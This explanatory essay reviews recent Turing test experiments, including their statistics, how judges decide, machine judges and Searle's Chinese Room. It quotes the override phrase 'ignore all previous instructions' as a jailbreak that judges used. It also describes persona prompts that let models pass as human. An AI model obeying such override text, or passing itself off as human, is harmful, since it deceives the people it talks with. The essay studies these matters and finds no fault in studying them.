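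The students were harder to fool. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students had more in common with their human witnesses and could ask about slang or places to eat on campus. They also asked more logic and maths questions, while the Prolific judges were more likely to ask about emotions or to dare the witness to say something taboo. But the students did better with all but one type of question, so the choice of questions can't be the whole explanation. The persona's age didn't help much either. It was 19, close to the students' average age of 21, but it did better among the Prolific participants, whose average age was 39.

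### Working through one result

The strongest single result in the table is GPT-4.5's 111 wins in 147 games against Prolific participants. If the judges had been guessing, the number of wins would vary around 147 ÷ 2 = 73.5, with a standard deviation of

√(147 × ½ × ½) ≈ 6.06.

The actual result is 37.5 wins above that average, or about 6.2 standard deviations. Guessing would produce 111 or more wins less than once in a billion such experiments. Jones and Bergen report a slightly smaller figure, z = 5.87, which comes from doing the calculation on logarithms of the odds:

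ln(111 ÷ 36) ÷ √(1/111 + 1/36) = 1.126 ÷ 0.192 ≈ 5.87.

A 95% confidence interval, the range of true win rates reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 68% to 82%. The 147 verdicts came from different judges, who each met this version of GPT-4.5 only once. Some human witnesses appeared in several games, which makes the interval a little too narrow, but correcting for this would not bring it near 50%.

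A win rate above 50% is much easier to establish than one equal to 50%. LLaMa won 49 of 108 games among students, and Jones and Bergen count this as a pass because 45% is not significantly below chance. But the confidence interval runs from 36% to 55%, so the result fits a machine that judges pick out 60% of the time almost as well as one they can't detect.

Under the same rule, GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt would pass among Prolific participants, where it won 42% of 76 games. With the same win rate over 300 games, it would have scored significantly below chance and failed. If passing requires only that judges not do significantly better than guessing, it is therefore easier to pass in a smaller experiment.

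Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that judges were not guessing at random, and judges in both groups recognised it significantly more often than chance. But this shows only that judges could detect a program as weak as ELIZA, which they took for human about 23% of the time. They might still miss a subtler imitation. GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt is a better control. Judges picked it out 64% of the time, so they were attentive enough to notice when the same model wrote differently.

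The most convincing result is still that GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt did significantly better than the human witnesses in both groups. This result doesn't depend on a failure to find a difference, and it is hard to attribute to inattentive judges, who would have chosen the machine about 50% of the time. One objection is that a machine chosen 73% of the time is plainly distinguishable from people. Jones and Bergen reply that if two people competed as witnesses, one of them might also regularly come across as more human than the other.

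### What the judges asked

In 61% of games the judges made small talk, asking about the witness's day or job. In half of the games they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19% they asked directly whether the witness was human, and in 13% they tested its awareness of things like the weather or the game's interface. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing used in his examples.

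Judges did best when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a *jailbreak*, a message meant to override the model's instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few judges tried either. Jones and Bergen note that these methods might work because they push a model into situations unlike its training, but the results might also reflect skilful judges being more likely to use them. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful. People have written so much about falling in love or feeling the wind on their faces that a model can easily imitate such writing.

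The judges' explanations also had little to do with intelligence. They mentioned style, such as a typo, in 27% of verdicts and how the conversation flowed in 23%. Many said they could just tell. Judges were most accurate when they mentioned how directly a witness handled questions, or that a witness didn't know something an AI would know. So to pass, a model now has to hide knowledge, as Turing's imagined machine had to hide its skill at arithmetic.

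Several judges chose ELIZA as the human for a similar reason, explaining that the witness was sarcastic or too rude to be an AI. They expected an AI to behave like polite assistants such as ChatGPT, and ELIZA didn't. The ELIZA effect therefore doesn't fully explain its score.

### Fifteen minutes with GPT-5

Jones and Bergen then ran a third study to test whether judges would do better with more time. They set the limit at 15 minutes and did not let judges stop early. The 205 participants, again from Prolific, completed 396 games. Conversations had about 22 messages each, nearly three times as many as before. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt, alongside LLaMa and ELIZA.

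GPT-5 passed with 89 wins in 150 games (59%), and LLaMa passed with 84 in 151 (56%). ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17%). The confidence interval for GPT-5's win rate runs from about 51% to 67%, and the model's lead over the human witnesses is only just significant after correcting for multiple tests, so its result is weaker evidence of beating people than GPT-4.5's.

The fall from 76% to 59% does not isolate the effect of ten extra minutes, because the model changed as well. LLaMa is a fairer comparison, since it had the same prompt in both studies and the judges came from the same website. It won 65% of the short games and 56% of the long ones. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in nine, so extra time may have helped judges a little or not at all. In the five-minute games, judges were better at detecting LLaMa in longer conversations, which is some evidence that extra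 time helped.

### Finland, with a prompt the model wrote

The American tests were all in English, and the models needed a prompt written by researchers. Segersven and Henttonen changed both conditions in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026). They ran a three-party test in Finnish in May 2026 with GPT-5.2, the most advanced model available on their university's service.

The researchers expected the model to fail and registered that prediction in advance. Finnish makes up a small share of language models' training text, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from written Finnish. Earlier research with the same kind of game had also found that second-generation Finnish Somalis, who grew up in Finland, had difficulty passing as members of the Finnish majority.

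Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt, rather than designing a character themselves. The suggested prompt told the imitator to be a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35, and to try to seem believable and ordinary rather than intelligent or helpful. It recommended incomplete sentences, hesitation, forgotten details and some sarcasm, and advised against lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly approval. The researchers added one instruction, which made each reply about as long as the human witness's reply to the same question. This removed a clue the judges might have used, but it also gave the model information that a human imposter would not have.

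The 36 participants played judge and witness at the same time, in games that lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Each judge sent a question to both witnesses, saw both answers, chose the human and explained the choice, and did this at least three times before giving a final verdict. Of the final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were wrong and 3 counted as undecided because the judge had marked them as uncertain. Segersven and Henttonen summarise this as an *identification ratio*:

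(correct − wrong) ÷ all verdicts = (17 − 16) ÷ 36 ≈ 0.03.

A ratio of 1 means that every judge was right, and 0 means that they did no better than chance. The ratio of 0.03 was not significantly different from 0, so the researchers concluded that the model had passed.

How strongly that result supports "indistinguishable" depends on its uncertainty. The judges' scores had a standard deviation of 0.97, so with 36 judges the standard error of the average is 0.97 ÷ √36 ≈ 0.16. The 95% interval extends 2.03 standard errors in each direction, from about −0.30 to 0.36. If each undecided verdict counts as half right, this corresponds to judges being right between 35% and 68% of the time. In Jones and Bergen's test, judges were right 64% of the time against GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt, which is within that range, so a model that detectable could easily have passed in Finland.

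An experiment of this size has an 80% chance of exposing a machine only if judges can identify it about 73% of the time. Estimating a win rate to within five percentage points would take about 385 games. Segersven and Henttonen also did not include a weak program such as ELIZA, so their test does not meet the second condition for a pass, that judges using the same test have detected weaker machines.

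The 178 verdicts that judges gave after individual questions are somewhat better evidence. Their average ratio was −0.03, with an interval from about −0.21 to 0.15, which means judges were right between 40% and 57% of the time. These figures rule out a machine that most judges could spot after a question or two, though some verdicts were early guesses.

The judges' explanations for individual verdicts are more informative than the average. Judges who went by language were wrong more often than right, with a ratio of −0.35. Those who looked for signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, did better, with a ratio of 0.14, and those who probed the known weaknesses of language models had a ratio of 0.29. Many judges treated colloquial Finnish as proof of a human author. In 23 such verdicts, they were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. One judge asked what advice the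 witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves, then chose the answer with a missing comma and a colloquial verb form over one that recommended buying Bitcoin at 18.

In games between people, an outsider's language is usually the best clue. Here it misled judges because they underestimated the model, which the average near zero doesn't show. The judges noticed that the two witnesses wrote differently, but many mistook which style was the model's. Judges who learned to match the styles correctly could do considerably better next time.

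### Ordinary judges, short games and no prizes

Critics of these experiments often say the judges were not good enough. One reader of Jones and Bergen's abstract on the Effective Altruism Forum tried the online version and found the human in two questions. When the reader asked "Hi, how many words are there in this sentence?", the machine answered eight and stuck to that when challenged. The human correctly answered nine and seemed confused at being asked to check. The reader thought nobody should say AI had passed until it had passed a much stricter test. Another commenter replied that Turing himself had written of an average interrogator and five minutes, but those words come from his forecast, not his criterion. A third had played as a witness and found it surprisingly hard to convince people that they were talking to a human.

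Turing's 1952 remark about experts supports using ordinary people as judges but leaves open whether experts would do better, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, the 2023 test on a public website, players who knew more about language models and had played more games detected AI more often. The website revealed the witness's identity after every round, so players could learn from their mistakes. Judges in the three-party studies got no such feedback, and knowledge of language models and frequent use of chatbots made no significant difference. The number of games completed mattered among the Prolific participants in the five-minute study, but not among the students.

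These findings concern people who rated their own knowledge, not people who study or build language models. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology and giving judges practice with feedback. The success of jailbreaks and nonsense messages is good reason to expect training to help, at least until developers teach models to handle these tactics.

The closest thing to an expert judge so far is someone who knows the person the machine is imitating. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system that imitated one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that author's private messages, and asked 20 friends and colleagues to identify the author in chats of up to ten minutes. Judges chose the author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. When the system took the author's place and a friend tried to imitate the author, judges chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds. Neither result differs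 significantly from chance. The first is compatible with judges being right 43% to 82% of the time, so it doesn't establish whether friends can distinguish the system from the author.

The objection about short games is much weaker now. The time limit in the 15-minute study was three times the usual one, and judges still could not identify the language models. Some of the Finnish games took more than an hour, but the judges spent part of that time answering questions as witnesses and asked only about five questions on average. These results don't show how the models would do against a specialist who questions one witness for two hours, as the bet between Kapor and Kurzweil requires. Jones and Bergen say that tests lasting an hour or more might be more demanding.

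Nobody paid the judges in these machine tests for being right. The students in San Diego received course credit, Temtsin and colleagues gave course credit or a $10 (New Zealand) voucher for taking part, and the Finnish participants entered a raffle for gift cards. Wellyanto and colleagues did offer prizes in their game between human players. Money might make judges ask harder questions, but a human witness who doesn't care about being recognised as human may still reply in a few bored words, which helps the machine. A fair test with prizes would therefore have to reward human witnesses for convincing the judge.

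All of these results come from typed conversation. Judges of spoken dialogue did better in *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested systems that listen and reply in speech. They were right 73% of the time overall, and 84% of the time on dialogues between a person and a machine. This does not count against a pass by Turing's rules, because he chose typing so that a voice would not decide the result. It is some reassurance for people who worry about being deceived on the telephone, as long as the systems still sound the way they did in the test.

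### Is a persona prompt coaching?

The gap between 36% and 73% for GPT-4.5 has led to the most serious dispute about these experiments. Turing said in 1951 that arranging a machine's experiences to produce an intended result would be cheating, but in 1952 he allowed tricks that made the machine seem more human. Temtsin and colleagues pointed out that the slangy young person in the 2024 test closely resembled Eugene Goostman, and suggested that the prompt, not the model, was responsible for the pass.

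Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that people wrote ELIZA's rules too. They argue that a language model without any prompt would fail for the trivial reason that it would admit to being an AI. They add that developers could train the behaviour into the model instead of prompting it, and they think this would not change the conclusion.

The comparison with ELIZA does not help them much, because most people would credit ELIZA's successes to Weizenbaum. Training the persona into the model doesn't answer Turing's 1951 complaint either, because that complaint was about preparing a machine through its experiences. Their point about the trivial failure is stronger. Developers train models to be helpful assistants that say what they are, which is itself a kind of coaching in the opposite direction, so a prompt that undoes this training seems no less fair.

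Goostman's character gave judges reasons to excuse bad answers, while GPT-4.5's persona mostly conceals how much the model knows, since judges don't expect a shy 19-year-old who types in slang to explain tax law. The prompt supplies a persona but no replies, so the model still has to invent a suitable answer to whatever the judge types and keep the character consistent. A terse character does share one of Goostman's advantages, because an introvert writes fewer words and so gives the judge less evidence.

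The prompt does supply a strategy, which people found by trial and error, so the 73% is a score for GPT-4.5 together with Jones and Bergen. This matters little for whether a machine can seem human, because anyone who wants a machine to pass for a person online can also write a prompt. It matters more for how well the score measures the model's intelligence. The basic prompt told GPT-4.5 that its goal was to convince the judge it was human. A person who understood that goal would probably realise that long, polished paragraphs were a bad idea, but the model mostly didn't. Bergen makes the same point in UC San Diego's announcement, saying that the models can appear human-like but are less able to "figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

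In the Finnish test, GPT-5.2 worked out a suitable strategy from a short description of the experiment, and many of its recommendations resemble those the American researchers had arrived at by testing. Newer models may therefore be able to devise a strategy themselves, whereas GPT-4.5 needed people to do it. But Segersven and Henttonen asked for the strategy as a separate step and did not test GPT-5.2 without it, so their experiment can't show whether the model would have used that strategy in a game if told only to convince the judge.

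The human witnesses received no coaching. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had followed the same instructions, to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. An experiment could easily check this by giving half the human witnesses the persona prompt. If their win rate against the machine rose to 50%, GPT-4.5's 73% win rate would mainly reflect a well-chosen persona.

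### Ordinary mistakes

Kabbach argues that the Turing test concerns normal intelligence, and he therefore expects language models to fail it. In his view, a machine must behave like an average person to pass, errors included, while developers build models such as ChatGPT to be correct and exceptionally capable. He calls the result "artificial smartness" and asks who needs machines that make mistakes. He leaves open the possibility that a language model could pass. He thinks someone could train one on new data to make mistakes, but they would have to be the mistakes normal people make, and identifying those mistakes is a serious scientific problem.

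Experiments suggest that language models do not pass as human without special prompting, partly because they answer too well. GPT-4o with the basic prompt won only 21% of its games, the judges in Restrepo Echavarría's study recognised GPT-4 by its superior answers, and a witness's ignorance was one of the best signs that it was human. Jones and Bergen overcame this without collecting data on normal human mistakes or retraining the models. Describing a character for the model to play was enough, presumably because the models had already learned from their training text how a wide range of people write, and by default they produce only the assistant that developers trained them to be.

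Kabbach could answer that the models reproduced the judges' idea of a normal person rather than real people. He notes that even the human witnesses in a Turing test behave as they think they should to seem normal. GPT-4.5's lead over real people fits this, since a perfect copy of the average witness would have won about half its games. To settle the matter, researchers would need to compare the mistakes in the models' messages with those in the human witnesses', and Jones and Bergen have published the transcripts of all their games.

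## How judges decide and what they miss

In the controlled tests, judges who relied on slang or spelling were often wrong, while the few who tried jailbreaks or nonsense words did well against the same models. A machine may therefore pass because its text is like human text, or because the judge doesn't notice the differences.

### Information in the text and information the judge uses

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They call the first a failure of *encoding*, in which the text contains no information about who wrote it, so no judge could do better than chance. Mahoney's case of a machine with exactly the same probabilities as people is an example. The second is a failure of *readout*, in which the text contains the information but the judge ignores or misreads it. An ordinary Turing test can't distinguish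 the two failures because it records only the judges' verdicts.

The texts were answers to the Strange Stories test, which psychologists use to study how people understand other minds. Each story involves something like a lie, irony or a misunderstanding, and ends with a question about a character. Zhao and colleagues paired 119 of GPT-4's answers with answers from people, and later did the same with 120 of GPT-5's. They used only correct answers, so judges couldn't use mistakes to identify the writer. They did not ask the models to imitate people.

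Each of 3,824 people read one story and one pair of answers. Half had to find the human's answer, and the other half had to find the machine's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also acted as judges, each on the pairs that included its own answers.

Some judges favour whichever answer comes first, which pulls their score towards 50% even if they can partly see the difference. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured *sensitivity*, written d′ ("d prime"):

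d′ = z(share of "first" verdicts when the right answer comes first) − z(share of "first" verdicts when it comes second)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from 50%, in standard deviations of a bell curve. A judge who says "first" 69% of the time whether or not that is right has a d′ of 0, because the verdicts depend only on habit. A judge who says "first" 69% of the time when that is right and 31% when it is wrong has a d′ of 1. A negative d′ means the judge tends to pick the wrong answer.

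| Judge | Pairs | d′ when finding the machine | d′ when finding the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | human and GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | human and GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | human and GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | human and GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

If judges don't favour either position, these figures mean that people were right about 71–75% of the time with GPT-4's answers and 55–65% with GPT-5's. As a judge, GPT-5 was right about 85% of the time, and probably more, because its d′ was near the maximum. Each pair's d′ came from only eight verdicts, and the correction for perfect scores limits it to about 2.6.

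People still did better than chance against GPT-5, so it did not pass, though it came close when they had to find the human, as judges do in a three-party Turing test. They did worse at this than at finding the AI, even though identifying either writer also identifies the other.

### What a simple classifier found

To measure encoding, Zhao and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on 12 features of the answers, including length, typos, punctuation and repetition. It compares the two answers in each pair on every feature, multiplies the differences by learned weights, and estimates which answer is human. It was right for 98% of the GPT-4 pairs and 93% of the GPT-5 pairs, so GPT-5 wrote more like people than GPT-4 did, but its answers were still easy to separate from theirs.

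The researchers chose the 12 features from the judges' own explanations, so at least one judge had already thought of each feature the classifier used. The classifier had an advantage because it had learned from labelled pairs how much each feature mattered and in which direction, whereas each person saw one pair and got no practice. Its results therefore show that the texts contained useful clues, but not that people couldn't learn to use them.

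A classifier can show that transcripts contain information distinguishing humans from machines, but its failure would not show that they contain none, because it might not measure the relevant features. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026), a classifier based on how often witnesses used particular words in chat transcripts scored 47%, no better than guessing. A small language model trained on the same labelled transcripts scored 78%.

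### Clues that go out of date

GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and length was the most useful clue. Judges relied on it and were mostly right. GPT-5's answers were not longer than people's, but had more punctuation and fewer typos. Judges made little use of those differences and continued to go by length. Zhao and colleagues think the judges may have been using habits that worked on older models.

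Differences between frequent and infrequent chatbot users fit this explanation. When the task was to find the machine, people who used chatbots at least a few times a week did better, and they paid attention to punctuation and typos instead of length. They had no such advantage when they had to find the human. People chose how much to use chatbots, so other differences between the groups could explain the results.

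Length misleads people in other tests too. Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, showed 203 people real Reddit discussions beside discussions a language model had generated on the same topic. The participants mistook the generated discussion for the real one 39% of the time. The researchers had told the models to match the length of the human comments, yet some of the most accurate participants said the AI comments were longer. Bouleimen and colleagues suspect the comments seemed longer because the models put less information into the same number of words. *A moral Turing test* asked people whether a human or an AI had written justifications for moral choices. Length and typos also influenced their guesses, and accuracy stayed below 75%.

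Zhao and colleagues also compared the judges' explanations with the features that predicted their choices. They scored the match from −1 to 1, where 1 means a judge described the right features and the right direction for each. People judging GPT-4's answers scored about 0.63. GPT-5 scored only 0.30 as a judge, despite its accuracy. Its explanations listed detail and an analytical tone as signs of a machine, but it tended to judge answers with those features as human.

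The reasons judges give are a poor guide to how they decide. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans in displaced and inverted Turing tests*, found that students and GPT models gave very similar reasons for their verdicts, such as an informal tone or unnatural replies. But the students and GPT-4 agreed on the verdict only 56% of the time.

### Reading a conversation or asking the questions

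Zhao's judges could not question the writers, which removes the main advantage of Turing's game. Rathi and colleagues measured the effect of this by giving 500 transcripts from the 2023 Turing test website to 109 students, who read 50 each. The people who had asked the questions were right 64.8% of the time, but the readers only 48.6%. The readers called the best GPT-4 witness human 78% of the time and real people human 58% of the time.

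Part of the gap may come from the participants, because the readers were psychology students and the original judges were website visitors. But the students recognised ELIZA 85% of the time, so they were not just guessing. They did worse on longer transcripts, perhaps because the original judges ended conversations as soon as something gave the witness away.

*Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, a larger project by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, found an even bigger difference. It ran 72,191 Turing-like tests with 1,916 human judges, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in October 2026 as *Turing-like tests for language and vision*. Most of the tests asked a judge whether a person or a machine had produced a single response, such as an image caption or a conversation. In the three language tasks, human judges' average accuracy was between 53% and 57%.

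Zhang and colleagues let judges question a person and GPT-3.5 live, and every judge identified the machine. GPT-3.5's replies sometimes identified it as an AI, showed too much technical knowledge, and came at a different speed from those of the people, who were typing on phones. Judges were also always right when the human players tried to imitate a machine. When the researchers replaced GPT-3.5 with a Llama 3 model and disabled its safeguards, judges made mistakes, but fewer when they had more exchanges.

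A good question gets different answers from the two witnesses, which gives the judge information that wasn't already in the text. Results from people who only read the text therefore can't establish how well a model would do against a skilled interrogator. Most people who encounter AI text online also only read it, so they are in a weaker position than a judge in a Turing test.

### Machines as judges

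In 1996 Stuart Watt proposed the *inverse Turing test*, in which the machine is the judge. He wanted to test "naive psychology", people's ordinary tendency to recognise minds like their own. A machine passes the test if it succeeds and fails at telling people from machines in the same cases as human judges. A machine that does much better than people would not pass, since it must be using something other than human intuition.

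Hager and colleagues built a modern version using 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute tests in San Diego and on Prolific. In each pair, the same person had questioned a human and a machine, and a language model acting as judge had to say which was which. The original judges, who had asked the questions themselves, were right 55% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time, GPT-5.5 76% and GPT-4 48%.

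GPTZero, a commercial detector, was the best judge, with 89%. It looks for the statistical patterns of language models, whose text tends to be more predictable than people's. It uses no model of the writer's mind, and Hager and colleagues conclude that the inverse test may not measure naive psychology at all.

When the witness had a persona prompt, the original judges were right only 40% of the time, because they often took the machine for the human. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 96% on language models and chatbots without a persona to 59% on those with one, and GPT-5.5's fell from 93% to 58%. GPTZero did about as well with a persona as without. The messages that fooled people therefore still carried information about their source, and the language models passed mainly because the judges failed to use it.

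GPTZero was right about ELIZA only 59% of the time, presumably because ELIZA's scripted replies don't resemble the language-model text GPTZero was trained on. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognised ELIZA every time.

### Speech and pictures

People can tell machines from humans more easily in speech than in text. The nine systems in *Human or Machine?* passed as human in only 7% to 31% of verdicts. Listeners who rated the recordings found that the systems followed the conversation nearly as well as people did. The systems were recognizable by their regular rhythm, misplaced stress, lack of emotion and scarcity of hesitations and breaths, and by their habit of agreeing with and praising the speaker.

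Nine general-purpose AI models judged the same recordings and averaged 45% accuracy, against 73% for people. Two-thirds of the test recordings contained a synthetic voice, so a judge who always answered "machine" would have scored 67%, but many of the models tended to answer "human". One version of GPT-4o recognised 96% of the human conversations but only 27% of those with a speech system, and almost none of those made by software reading a script aloud.

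The researchers then trained one of the nine models, Qwen2.5-Omni, to rate each recording on 18 qualities, such as rhythm and emotion, and to base its verdict on the ratings. Its accuracy on the same recordings rose from 42% to 96%, so the untrained model had failed to use information they contained.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap for pictures. Their judges had to say whether a person or a machine had named the main colour in an image, listed three objects in it, or produced a pattern of eye movements while looking at it. The judges averaged about 57% correct in each task. A simple trained classifier did much better on objects and eye movements, at around 80%, but worse than the judges on colours.

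Of the language models in the conversation task, the chatbot Blenderbot was the hardest for human judges to detect and the easiest for the classifier, which saw only one sentence at a time. Zhang and colleagues think people follow the meaning of a conversation and pay little attention to the statistics of single sentences.

### Why the scores for machine judges differ

Taken together, these studies seem to disagree about whether machines are good judges.

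| Study | Material | People | Machine judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and colleagues | single chat transcripts | 49% reading, 65% asking | GPT-4: 36% |
| Hager and colleagues | pairs of chat transcripts | 55% asking | GPT-4: 48%; GPT-5.5: 76%; Claude Opus 4.6: 78%; GPTZero: 89% |
| Zhao and colleagues | pairs with GPT-5's answers | about 55–65% | GPT-5: about 85% |
| Zhang and colleagues | single image captions | 57% | trained classifier: 78% |
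| *Human or Machine?* | recorded speech | 73% | general models: 45%; trained model: 96% |

Most of the disagreement comes from using "machine judges" for very different things. The low scores come from general-purpose models untrained for the task, mostly older ones. Some of those models did detect a difference between humans and machines but got the labels backwards. When GPT-4 had to find the human in Zhao's experiment, it treated long answers as human. Its d′ was negative, so reversing its verdicts would have made it a fairly good judge. In Rathi's study, GPT-4 as judge called real people human 35% of the time and the best GPT-4 witness human 71% of the time.

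Experience with the task also helps. GPT-4's accuracy in Rathi's study rose from 36% to 58% when it judged 50 transcripts in a row and could refer back to earlier ones, without being told which verdicts were right. Training on labelled examples helps more, but the benefit depends on the number of examples. When Zhang and colleagues trained their classifiers on only as many examples as the human judges had practised with, people did better on captions and colours, the two were about equal on conversations, and the classifiers stayed ahead on the other three tasks.

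Machine judges may also recognise familiar text. In Hager's study, the best judges were newer than the models they judged and might have seen those models' writing in training. In Zhao's experiment, GPT-5 judged its own answers, written in its ordinary style. Judges in Hager's study scored lower when witnesses had a persona, which suggests that GPT-5 would have done worse if the answers had been written in character.

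### Questions from rock climbers

Judges can also do better when they have expertise in the subject that the machine lacks. Segersven and Arminen (2025), in *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, ran a pilot study in which rock climbers asked whatever questions they thought would distinguish ChatGPT-4 from another climber. ChatGPT-4 was convincing in several areas, including climbing slang and facts, but it couldn't talk convincingly about bodily experience, such as fear on the rock and the discipline of training.

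French predicted something close to this in 1990, except that the climbers needed no prepared survey, because they knew from their own lives what a good answer sounds like. Segersven and Henttonen restate a general rule from earlier sociological studies in which people from one group try to pass as members of another. The rule is that judges succeed when they are better at recognising a member than the imitator is at sounding like one. By this rule, a model could pass with the general public and fail with climbers, nurses or any other group that shares an experience.

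It is less clear whether bodily questions would still expose a newer model. In the Finnish test of GPT-5.2, judges who relied on signs of physical or sensory experience were right half the time, but they gave only 14 such verdicts and were not specialists, so the result doesn't contradict the climbers. A larger test with climbers and a current model would settle the question.

### What a pass says about the machine and about the judge

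Passing is still an achievement, because the machine has answered unplanned questions with replies that these judges accept as human. Turing counted only how often the judges were wrong, so by his criterion it doesn't matter whether they failed because the texts were alike or because they looked for the wrong things. But a pass does not show that the machine's text is the same as a person's, and GPTZero's results show that in the best-known case it was not.

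A pass reflects which clues judges trusted at the time. Those clues can stop working when a new model appears, as length did, or improve as people get used to chatbots, so an unchanged model could pass this year and fail next year. Hager and colleagues have not published their detailed analysis of judges' errors, because a list of clues might lead developers to tune models to this one benchmark instead of making them better at recognising machines in general.

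The clues that expose a machine also differ in importance. In Zhao's experiment, both answers in every pair were correct, and GPT-5's punctuation and lack of typos gave it away. A judge who identifies a machine this way learns almost nothing about its intelligence, and neither does a judge who is fooled because the machine adds typos. The climbers found a more serious weakness in ChatGPT-4, which knew the words for climbing but could not talk convincingly about what it is like to climb.

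## Thought experiments about conversation without understanding

Climbers could expose ChatGPT-4 because it talked unconvincingly about fear on the rock. Suppose a later machine talked convincingly about that too, and no judge, however expert, ever found a question that exposed it. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether such a machine would have to understand what it said. They rely mainly on imagined cases, where they can stipulate that the conversation is perfect and then ask what might still be missing.

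### Turing on other people's minds

Jefferson had demanded that a machine feel the thoughts and emotions behind its sonnet. Turing replied that, on the strictest version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking. By the same standard, the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man. This is solipsism, the view that one can be certain only of one's own mind. Turing allowed that it might be the most logical view, but he said it makes conversation difficult, since A will believe that A thinks and B does not, while B believes the reverse. People avoid this argument, he wrote, by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

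Turing replied that we cannot observe other people's thoughts, so we credit them with thinking because of how they behave. If behaviour is good enough evidence for them, it is good enough for a machine that behaves the same way. Anyone who credits people with thought should therefore either credit the machine too or become a solipsist. Turing accepted that consciousness was mysterious, but doubted that we had to solve the mystery before judging whether a machine thinks.

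The weak point is the step from people to machines. The philosopher Tim Maudlin criticized it in 2026 in the discussion under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a Daily Nous post about a *Nature* comment that credited current AI with general intelligence. Maudlin compared the inference to shopping for fruit. A quick look is enough to identify fruit in a grocery store, unless the shopper knows that many people have been making imitation fruit and that some may be on the shelf. That shopper is using more of the evidence, not showing bias against the items. Likewise, when we hear good conversation from a person, we also know that it came from a human brain, and Maudlin thinks we are right to count that as evidence.

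This answers Turing's charge of inconsistency, but it shows only that the same conversation is weaker evidence of thought in a machine than in a person, not that the machine lacks thought. Maudlin would want reason to believe that the machine produces its answers in a way appropriately like ours, and he would find that easier to believe of an evolved silicon-based alien than of an engineered computer. He also concedes that nobody yet understands how we produce our answers, which makes his standard hard to apply.

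An essay in The New Atlantis complains that Turing merely asserts that fooling some number of observers for some length of time would justify calling a machine a thinker. That is a little unfair, because his paper does distinguish good evidence from bad. He took Jefferson's phrase "an easy contrivance" to cover something like a recording of a person reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on from time to time. A recording cannot answer follow-up questions, as the witness does in Turing's oral exam about the sonnet. When the witness says that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day, the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison. The witness answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

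Turing's evidence was a machine's ability to keep giving good answers to questions nobody had prepared it for. Two philosophers later imagined machines that could do this but, they argued, still lacked what Turing was looking for.

### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* against *strong AI*, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. He did not object to *weak AI*, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. His example was a program by Roger Schank at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The story leaves out whether he ate it, but the program could answer that he did not, because its programmers had given it a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants.

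Searle imagines being locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. He then receives two more batches, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and choosing which ones to hand back. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call what he hands back the answers. In time he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand any Chinese. When the people outside give him stories and questions in English, he answers equally well, but this time he understands them.

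The argument runs as follows:

1. In the room, Searle does everything a computer does when it runs the program.
2. He does not understand Chinese.
3. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.
4. A person could follow the rules of any other program in the same way, so no program is enough for understanding.

Searle later restated the Chinese Room argument as a derivation from axioms: programs deal only with the form of symbols, minds have meanings, and form alone is not enough for meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* also covers this version.

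According to the best-known objection, the *systems reply*, Searle is only one part of the room, much as a processor is one part of a computer, and the whole system, including the rules, scratch paper and stored symbols, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and symbols and do the work in his head, outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Some defenders say that the man would then contain two subsystems, one for each language. Searle replies that the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He adds that if input, output and a program in between were enough for understanding, we would have to say that the stomach understands things too.

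Memorising the rules doesn't settle the matter, though. Someone could memorise the rules of Turing's paper machine, which played chess, without knowing what they were about. That person would not know how to play, yet following the rules would produce a real game, with good moves and bad ones. The operator's ignorance is therefore a poor guide to what the whole process does. Searle could answer that playing chess requires only legal moves while understanding requires something more, but he would be assuming what he set out to prove. He can fairly complain in return that defenders of the systems reply simply insist that the system understands because it answers well. The thought experiment does establish that whoever carries out a program need not understand what it is about, but it leaves open whether anything else in the room does.

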